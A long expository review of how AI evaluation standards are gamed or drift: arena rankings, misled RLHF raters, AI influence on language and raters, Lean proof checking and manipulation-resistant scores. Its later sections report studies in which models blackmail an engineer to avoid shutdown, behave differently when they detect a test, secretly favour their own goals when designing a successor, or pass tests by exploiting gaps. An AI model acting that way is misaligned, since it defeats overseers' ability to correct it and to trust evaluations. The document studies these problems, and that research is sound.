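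Access to Chatbot Arena's data can also help. Singh and colleagues trained models on the same amount of data but varied the share from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data.

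The Decoder reported that LMArena's operators were reviewing some of the recommendations, including fairer rules for deciding which models visitors see. The operators rejected the idea that testing several versions automatically gives a company an advantage, and their reply is still on LMArena's site. Even if they are right about the size of the effect, a high score is much stronger evidence that visitors prefer a model's answers in a blind comparison than that the answers are true, since visitors don't have to check them.

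### Better conditions for judging

Defenders of human feedback can reply that these raters were hurried, inexpert or unable to look things up, and that people judge much better with time, training, tools and access to the truth. The experiments support much of this, especially the point about access to the truth.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of imitated human approval. Correctness improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often. In the reading task, people had still decided which answers were correct, but they had taken as long as they liked and had never read the model's arguments, so those arguments could not influence them. The 23-point gain in accuracy that Chandna and colleagues found also depended on access to the passages, since accuracy stayed near chance without them.

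Tools and extra time have a weaker record. The students could run every program and had ten minutes to do it, yet they accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. If a bug affects one input in ten, three random tests will miss it 73% of the time, and 34 will miss it about 3% of the time. But if the bug affects only very large inputs, testing more small ones won't find it. Training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, so the remaining bugs were likely to be ones that simple tests miss. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the raters' time or skill, so their results can't show how much another ten minutes or a more experienced programmer would have helped.

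There is even less evidence on expertise. OpenAI's testers did better than its users, but that is only one case, and the testers couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

Automated help can fail in new ways. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It recognized faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from the Wen team's own RLHF model. Wu tested 15 language models as substitute judges. Most detected the error when someone calmly attributed the wrong choice to them, while people rarely did. But under explicit social pressure, the typical model abandoned its choice about 91% of the time.

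Better raters don't remove the reward model's own errors, so a developer who collects better ratings for training must also have people check the trained model's answers. Those checks are most useful when raters can find out what is true before they rate an answer. For example, a shopper could rate the assistant after the product arrives, when a false claim about the product's features would lower the rating. Equivalent ratings of career or long-term investment advice might take years to collect.

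## Do people and new texts remain independent of AI?

Over months or years, people who read a lot of AI output may start to write like it, let it do their rating, or come to want different things. This differs from being fooled by a convincing wrong answer, which may leave a rater's standards unchanged. New text also changes as AI writes more of it. Developers later use these people and texts to train and judge models, so a model's score can rise because the standard has moved toward the model.

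### Chatbot words in human speech

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more often than people did. Those words then became more common in writing, but writers could have pasted them from a chatbot without adopting them. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines unscripted speech.

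They first had OpenAI's models edit human-written texts to find out which words the models favored. They then transcribed 824,634 podcast conversations, the latest from April 2026. To estimate how common each favored word would have been without ChatGPT, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that the models don't favor and that had followed the same trend until ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

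In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words the models favored most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly. But "delve" became slightly less common in sports podcasts, and after mid-2024 it fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once they associated it with AI. OpenAI's newer models also used it less.

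*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise of such words in unscripted speech, but it raises the possibility that the models overused words that were already spreading, and so amplified a change they didn't start. Yakura and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with 28 false release dates before the real one, and found no similar acceleration. An older trend is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although podcast data can't show whether a speaker picked up a word from a chatbot, an article or a colleague.

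An experiment with 496 people showed that a chatbot can have this effect directly. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. But the experiment was a single session, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

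Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language is no longer an "independent external anchor" for training models. This goes further than their data, which cover words but not judgments. Changes in vocabulary also have little direct effect on log-loss. If a word that made up one in 100,000 words becomes 44% more frequent, a model that still expects the old frequency will have an average log-loss only about a millionth higher than necessary. The change in vocabulary would matter more if people who pick up AI's words also started to prefer AI's answers, but the podcast study and the experiment didn't test that.

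### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters can also lose their independence by handing the work to a model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, used a language model when asked to summarize a text.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that the rate of suspected AI use depends heavily on where researchers recruit people. In the summer of 2025 they ran a survey about drones with 250 participants and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted answers. They suspected under 10% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific of using AI, but over 80% on Mechanical Turk. When they asked one Prolific group not to use AI, they detected no use in that group. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made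 the answers worse.

Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm their suspicions. Their participants also had to write answers, whereas RLHF raters often only choose between two, so they have less to paste. We therefore can't infer from these rates how many RLHF raters use AI.

Peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers, shows more clearly what happens to the scores. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) covers 28,028 reviews for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. According to the summary in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted, and they gave scores about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper. In matched pairs of similar papers, those with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher, or 4.9 points higher for borderline papers. Comparing reviews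 of the same paper rules out differences in quality between papers, but reviewers who use AI may be more lenient or more rushed than those who don't.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that AI-assisted reviewers scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than human reviewers did, and human-written papers 0.25 points higher. The difference may arise because AI-assisted reviews tend to give middling scores and AI-assisted papers get lower scores on average, rather than because AI favors its own work. Suppose AI help with reviewing moves every score 30% of the way toward 6. Without any favoritism, a paper that would have scored 5 gains 0.3 points and one that would have scored 4 gains 0.6.

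The practice has probably spread since. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, a maker of detection software, that about 21% of official ICLR 2026 reviews were entirely AI-generated.

### Suggestions on the screen

Even raters who make every decision themselves may follow an AI's advice. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 people labeled quotations from community conversations. In the main part, five people chose themes for each of 200 quotations about health and vaccination, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some raters saw themes suggested by GPT-4, and others saw no suggestions.

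Without suggestions, the overlap between the group's themes and GPT-4's was 40%. With suggestions it was 81–87%, and labeling the suggestions as AI-generated made little difference. Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels to grade GPT-4. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrong labels, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times, so the whole gain came from the change in the human labels.

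The suggestions may have improved some labels by pointing out themes that people had overlooked. The unassisted group wasn't a perfect standard either, since its members often disagreed, but their disagreement showed that the task was difficult. When the suggested themes were already highlighted, agreement among all five people rose from 8% to 38%. Researchers usually take such agreement as a sign of reliable labels, but here it arose partly because everyone had seen the same suggestions.

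This is good evidence that AI advice changes what people record. It doesn't show whether their opinions changed lastingly, because nobody asked the participants to label the quotations again later without help.

### Training people to fit the formula

Developers can also change raters' answers deliberately. Learning from ratings requires assuming a formula for how people choose. If the formula is wrong, developers can improve it or teach people to choose as it assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried teaching people.

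Participants compared short routes in a delivery game, where a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. Route A goes three moves directly away from the goal and collects two coins, and route B goes three moves toward the goal. One formula, partial return, adds up the points earned on the route shown. A earns −1 and B earns −3, so the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time.

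Another formula, regret, measures how far a route falls short of the best possible play. Route B has a regret of zero because it goes straight to the goal. After route A, the vehicle is 13 moves from the goal and can finish with −1 − 13 + 50 = 36 points, compared with 40 for the best play, so A's regret is 4. This formula predicts that people will choose B about 98% of the time. If people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return, it will learn the wrong rewards.

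Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing people's choices. Showing people each route's partial return or regret (in groups of about 40) and training them to use one of the formulas (in groups of ten) both moved their choices significantly toward the corresponding formula. Rewording the question helped only in some cases. The training transferred poorly to a second game, where people trained in partial return still followed it somewhat but people trained in regret did not, possibly because the task had tired them.

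A better fit didn't always produce a better result. Training people in regret helped the algorithm learn rewards that led to near-optimal play, but training them in partial return gave comparatively poor results.

The researchers say they changed only how people expressed their preferences, not what they wanted. That claim is reasonable for a game whose rewards the researchers had set and taught to the participants. But when people rate essays or advice, nobody has a list of what the raters want, so a developer who trained them couldn't tell whether they were expressing their views more accurately or had replaced those views with the formula. The raters' agreement with the formula would also stop being evidence that it describes people.

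### Which self should judge?

If AI can change what people want, developers need to decide which wants count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but a system could turn him into someone who does. He rates the first one he is shown at −100 points. After that he is a believer, and he rates each further one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

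| Whose judgment counts | What the system does to Bob | Weakness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| His earlier self | Leaves him alone | If he had started as a believer, it would keep him one |
| His later self | Converts him | It approves any influence that the later self endorses |
| The self he would have been without AI | Leaves him alone | It also gives up on AI helping people to improve their values |
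| All his possible selves, who must agree | Nothing | It may forbid almost everything |

Carroll and colleagues show that the earlier self isn't always the safest choice, even though the system gains nothing by changing it. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his earlier self will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

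Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each one either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The numbers alone can't show whether influence is undesirable, because the same numbers would describe good teaching if we replaced the conspiracy theories with a subject that a pupil dreads and later loves. The examples are constructed, so they show which incentives a training rule can create, not how often real systems change people. But Carroll and colleagues point out that standard RLHF resembles the rule that favors the later self, because raters judge an answer after it may have persuaded them.

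Using a person's uninfluenced judgment as the standard is also difficult in practice, because nobody can observe what that person would have thought without AI. Researchers can estimate this for a group by using unassisted participants, as Schroeder and colleagues did. This shows how far AI moved the average judgment, but not which individuals would have changed their minds anyway.

### How much new text AI writes

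AI now writes a large part of the new text that could replace old test material. No existing model can have memorized this text, but it may still not be independent of AI. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, a share that had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 29.5% for .com sites, but only about 6% for American government (.gov) and university (.edu) sites.

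Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center analysis of the same archive, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram, but Pew reported the share of pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for errors. Errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, it would have to catch only 28% of AI-written pages for a true share of 32.8% to produce a 10% flag rate. The teams probably also differed in which pages they included and how much AI editing they counted.

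Those figures cover all pages online, including old ones. Pew found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* describes a separate study that put the share at about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. The share is rising, so it is probably higher among the newest pages.

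Visokay and colleagues infer from patterns in a text whether a person or AI wrote it. They estimate how often detectors wrongly flag human writing by running them on pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text. If people adopt AI's style, detectors will wrongly flag today's human writing more often than they flag those old pages, so the team allowed the error rates to change over time.

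Testing models on a mixture of human and AI text can make them look better at prediction than they are. Suppose a model has a log-loss of 0.9 on human writing and 0.6 on AI writing, which it finds more predictable. If AI's share of the test text rises from zero to 24%, the model's log-loss falls from 0.9 to about 0.83, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Stories about AI that change AI

New text that describes how AIs behave can also change how models behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic articles, stories and other documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the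 other's.

Tice and colleagues then asked each model, as an AI assistant, to choose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The researchers had written synthetic documents about only some of the scenarios.

| Training text | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
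|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the fairer test, because the documents can't have taught the models those answers. Favorable documents still had a large effect there, but unfavorable ones had none. The evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse therefore comes mainly from filtering it out, which lowered the rate from 40% to 22%. But the filter flagged over 9% of the training data, and the team replaced the flagged text with other text, so the models may have differed in ways other than their exposure to bad examples.

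The effect also survived further training. After the same training in following instructions and avoiding harm, and when prompted to behave well, the model trained on favorable documents made bad choices 9% of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about AIs behaving badly also did better than the ordinary one after this training, which a simple self-fulfilling prophecy wouldn't explain. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and choosing the better of two described actions is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

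These studies measured only how text affects models. The loop is complete if models also write much of the text about AI that later models learn from. The growth of AI writing on the web makes that plausible, but the web studies didn't measure how much of the text about AI was written by models.

### Freezing the standard or letting it move

Developers could avoid all three loops by freezing the standard, using only text and ratings from before ChatGPT. Nothing AI does now can alter those. Such a record can be valuable. Without old web pages, Visokay and colleagues would have known much less about how often their detectors were wrong.

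But a frozen standard becomes outdated. In the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied, words such as "vaccine" surged in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic, and "gpu" became more common as machine learning grew. A test that used only text from 2019 would penalize a model for expecting these words as often as people now use them. Old text has also had more time to end up in training data.

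Freezing human judgments does more harm, because people change their minds for good reasons. A doctor who has read new research will rate some medical advice differently, and a frozen standard would count the new rating as an error. Carroll and colleagues call the general problem reward lock-in, where a system trained on someone's old preferences keeps acting on them after the person's preferences change. Collecting new ratings regularly solves this only if AI hasn't already changed the raters. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them in every new round of ratings.

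Keeping an old standard alongside a living one lets developers see how much the living one has shifted. In the school, suppose the program's essays averaged 70 last year and the new version's essays average 76 this year. The engineer can ask today's teachers to regrade last year's essays without telling them which essays are old. If the old essays now average 75, five of the six points came from a change in the teachers' grading.

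Regrading doesn't show why the teachers changed. To find out, the engineer could assign some of them at random to read many of the program's essays and others to read none. If only the first group becomes more generous, the program's essays have changed their judgment. The grades still can't show whether these teachers have noticed merits they used to miss or have just become used to the style, so someone has to decide that.

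## Which standards have resisted gaming, and why?

Programs that check mathematical proofs have held up under very strong optimization pressure. A proof checker also returns the same result for the same proof every time, whereas a teacher's taste can drift over a year of reading. A few other standards have partly held up because their designers expected people to try to beat them, developers kept them out of training, or somebody noticed in time that they had stopped working.

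### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a programming language in which people can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a small program called the kernel does the checking, and other programs can check the same proof independently. (Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect.)

When the goal is a valid proof of a particular statement, Lean checks the goal itself. As long as its kernel works, there is no gap between passing the check and meeting the goal, so stronger optimization has nothing to exploit. Even if an AI system submits a million invalid proofs, Lean will reject them all. Grades are only indirect evidence of good writing, so a program that writes a million essays will probably find one that teachers overrate.

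The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. They would have had much less reason for confidence if the agents had spent those 88 hours trying to convince human readers.

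Lean checks a proof only against the statement as written, so someone still has to check that the statement is the intended one. In OpenAI's theorem, for example, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows this, but a reader has to look at the statement to learn that the force is there.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that uses them without excluding zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

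A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous than one that makes it false, which would come to light because nobody could prove it. If someone accidentally limited the exponent n in Fermat's Last Theorem to multiples of 4, Lean would accept an argument that Fermat knew in the seventeenth century.

Code can also prove less than a reader assumes. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, according to Xena, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said the code covered the main theorems, so this wasn't gaming. But anyone who counted all 290 main results as computer-checked would have been wrong about roughly one in eight.

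Reading the statement is usually easy for an expert, but not always. The company Axiom Math used AI to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the crucial definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the list's exceptional cases. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This evidence is weaker for a definition that is too broad, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

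### What a checked proof leaves unchecked

Mathematicians often want to learn from a proof as well as know that the theorem is true, so they read the version in ordinary language, which Lean doesn't check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's approval therefore showed that the theorem was true, but not that the original argument worked.

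Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes result. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim the paper is wrong, but the paper's intermediate steps still need ordinary peer review.

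The kernel can fail too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that exploited a bug in the kernel. The developers say they fixed the bug an hour after receiving a report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). According to the release notes from Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to prove anything. A separate checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had another one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

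Training that rewards proofs that Lean accepts would reward such an exploit as much as a real proof. Independent checkers make exploits harder to find, since one proof has to get past all of them, but the Kumar case shows this is possible. Keeping the theorem statement out of the proof writer's control also helps. Comparator, a tool on Lean's package site, takes the theorem from a separate challenge file and allows only listed axioms, so a solution can't replace the theorem or assume what it was supposed to prove. But Comparator still relies on the kernel, and the July bug got past it.

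### Software tests only sample the goal

Programmers usually check code by running it on examples. Suppose a program should square whole numbers, and the tests check that it turns 3 into 9 and 5 into 25. A program that contains only those two answers will pass, although it can't square 4. Requiring a proof that the output is n² for every n would rule that program out.

Models exploit this gap. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass its two easy tests, but its programs barely became more correct. GPT-5.2 passed the tests for 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from memory in at least one case.

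Developers can sometimes replace tests with proofs. De Moura describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the existing tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) recounts how a programmer then tested the verified library with many unusual inputs. The tests turned up two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, according to a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026). One let an attacker make the program stop responding, which nobody had written a requirement to prevent. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed to be correct.

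The verified code held up very well, but the proof could cover only the requirements that somebody had written down. "Decompressing a file gives back the original" is easy to state exactly. Nobody has a comparable definition of a clear explanation or sound advice, so those goals still need scores that can be wrong.

### Scores designed for strategic writers

Researchers usually judge an automatic score for text by how closely it agrees with human ratings. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this statistical alignment and argue that it isn't enough once people or models are trying to raise the score. They also require strategic alignment, which means that a writer shouldn't gain by leaving out information or by embellishing a text without adding information. Log-loss has a similar property for forecasts, because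 forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

Xu and colleagues studied scores that compare a text with a reference, such as another reviewer's report on the same paper. They used seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They tested whether the scores fell when a text lost information by deleting every other sentence, compressing the text to about a tenth of its length, or having a model write a review from the abstract alone. They tested whether the scores resisted manipulation by rephrasing texts, adding empty filler, or making every claim more extreme.

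In one experiment, language models used as judges agreed best with people but were easy to manipulate. A method based on mutual information resisted every manipulation tested.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings, across four datasets | Failures to penalize lost information (of 37 tests) | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
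| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| Mutual information, whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Mutual information, separate statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The version in the last row breaks the reference into separate statements and uses a model to check what share of them the text supports. It then subtracts the share supported in a reference from an unrelated task. Suppose a review supports six of ten statements in another review of the same paper, and two of ten in a review of a different paper. Its score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If the reviewer adds generic praise that matches one more statement in each reference, the score stays at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

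The method relies on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If X is a text, Y is a reference written independently for the same task, and X′ is a rewritten version of X, then

information shared by X′ and Y ≤ information shared by X and Y

as long as whoever rewrote the text had no further information about Y. Polishing can therefore preserve or destroy information about the task, but it can't create any.

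In practice, a model has to estimate the shared information. If its average error never exceeds ε, a rewrite can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. That guarantee is useful only if ε stays small for every possible rewrite, including strange ones unlike anything in the model's training data. The gibberish that a leading reward model scored highly shows how large such errors can become when a search exploits them.

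Zero failures out of 30 is also limited evidence on its own, because a score that gave every text the same number would achieve it too. The whole-text version comes close to this, since it missed 15 of the 37 losses of information. The statement version is more convincing because it missed only three. Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as an ordinary judge but not when Xu and colleagues used it inside this method, so the design accounts for much of the improvement.

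The method's resistance to gaming comes with a weaker correlation with human ratings than GPT-5-mini's on all four datasets. Xu and colleagues also tested only a fixed list of manipulations, and they recommend testing against an adversary that searches for new ones. So far, there is good evidence that the method resists simple tricks but little evidence that it would hold up as a training reward.

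### Why using a score less can make it more informative

A score's designer can also reduce gaming by making less depend on the score. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) worked out how much less should depend on it. In their model, people differ in how well they can inflate their figures, and the designer can't tell who is good at it. Subtracting the same amount from everyone, as Hennessy and Goodhart's method does in the simplest case, therefore doesn't recover their true figures.

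Suppose a college awards scholarships according to a test score and wants the amounts to match students' aptitude. Aptitude and access to coaching each have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated. If each extra point on the test is worth β units of scholarship, students respond in proportion to β:

score = aptitude + β × coaching

Once the college has corrected for the average effect of coaching, its average squared error is

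(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the cost of responding too little to aptitude, and the second is the cost of rewarding coaching.

| Weight on the score (β) | How the college chooses it | Average squared error | Share of score variation due to aptitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From old scores, before scholarships depended on them | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.68 | By refitting until the weight stops changing | 0.32 | 68% |
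| 0.59 | By minimizing the error, allowing for coaching | 0.29 | 74% |

With a weight of 1, the college does no better than if it ignored the test and gave every student the same amount. If it refits the weight to each year's results, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and settles at 0.68. This is a stable model in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, but not the best one. Lowering the weight slightly below 0.68 does almost no direct harm, because the college is already using the scores as well as it can, and it discourages some coaching, which makes the scores more informative.

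The college then has to keep the weight at 0.59 even though its own data will seem to justify a higher one, since each extra point on the test will go with 0.74 units of aptitude in its records. If the college raises the weight, coaching will increase and the advantage will disappear. Frankel and Kartik point out that competition makes this restraint harder. A bank that gives credit data less weight than they currently deserve will lose out to banks that don't, so the improvement may require government intervention.

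Their result can reverse if the designer also values the ability to game the score, as a college might if it wants students who are good at preparing for tests. The result also assumes that manipulation grows in proportion to the reward. As manipulation gets easier, the best weight on the score falls toward zero. In AI training, a trick may take no effort, so even a small weight on a flawed score can be too much. A developer may do better to use the score only for checking.

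### Tests kept out of training

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers compared training on a test with training on something quite different. They put models in fictional dilemmas where bad behavior would help the model reach its goal, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly 22% of the time.

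The team first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this training, it fell to about 1%.

Training on scenarios similar to these test scenarios almost eliminated the misbehavior they measure, but it did not improve results on the team's automated audits, which cover a much wider range of misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

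They then tried a dataset in which a human user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. It had about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of test-like scenarios. It also reduced bad behavior in the three scenarios to about 1%, and this time the audits improved as well. Fictional stories and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped. In a separate experiment, these stories and documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

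The researchers think that teaching reasons works better than only showing correct behavior. Their results support this, but reasons can't fully explain them, since the best test-like examples included reasons too. The advice dataset also drew on many parts of Anthropic's principles, so variety may have mattered. The quality of the advice clearly mattered, because when the team skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece to fit the principles better, the rate of bad behavior was 19% instead of 1%.

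The more important result for standards is that the audits could distinguish two models that looked equally good on the original test, because nobody had trained the models on audit-like cases. But an audit becomes less independent of training if developers use it to choose between versions, and Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets. A reusable holdout limits how much each check reveals, but it was designed for simple numerical scores, not for long conversations that researchers read to find out what went wrong.

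### When a model can recognize a test

An audit can also mislead if the model behaves differently during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this by design, using software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. A language model might learn to do the same without anyone intending it. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so an auditor who always used the name Claude would have underestimated the problem.

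*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a limit on what tests can establish, which it calls the Alignment Verifiability Problem. Tests can't distinguish between two explanations of a model's behavior if both give every possible test result the same probability. Suppose one model always refuses dangerous requests, and another refuses only when something in the prompt suggests a test. If every test contains such a clue, both models pass every time. An evaluator who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of having the second model should still think so after a million passes.

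This conclusion depends on every test containing the clue. If 1% of tests lack it and the second model always fails those, that model has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 tests. After 500 passes, the evaluator's 10% suspicion should then fall below 0.1%. A few realistic tests can therefore add a great deal of evidence, even though more tests with the clue add none. But the evaluator may not know which clues the model uses, so it is hard to know whether a test is realistic.

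Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to show that such a model can exist. It complied perfectly when a prompt explicitly identified the task as an evaluation, but its behavior changed when the prompt only implied this. Producing this behavior took ordinary training and no unusual abilities. But the model was trained to behave this way, so the demonstration doesn't show how common the problem is in released models.

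Tests remain useful for finding failures, since misbehavior in a test shows that a model can misbehave. But tests alone can't rule out that a model behaves differently when it isn't being tested. Santos-Grueiro suggests looking inside the model for further evidence. That might distinguish the two models in the example, but such methods can also fail, like the detector that Wen and colleagues tested.

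### Replacing standards that have worn out

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that planning to replace a standard when it stops working isn't enough, because each new test only delays the next failure. They want regulators, auditors and standards organizations to monitor their own instruments and study what each failure reveals about the whole system of evaluation.

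One comparison is the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a mirror whose shape was off by about two microns, roughly a fiftieth of the width of a human hair. The mirror had passed its tests because the instruments were badly calibrated, and nobody had made an effective independent check. Repeating the tests with the same instruments would not have revealed the error.

Gasser and colleagues propose regular independent reviews, evaluators with different incentives, and sunset clauses, under which a test expires unless somebody shows that it still works. They list four warning signs:

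- scores suddenly approach the maximum
- the leading systems' scores bunch together
- scores improve but results in real use don't
- test material turns up in training data

Scores near the maximum can come from gaming or from real mastery of a task. If two models improve from 60% and 80% to 97% and 98%, their scores bunch together whether or not anybody gamed the test. A gap between test scores and performance in real use is better evidence of gaming, but somebody has to measure that performance separately. A March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cited by Gasser and colleagues, found that monitoring after release was still underdeveloped and received far less attention than testing before release.

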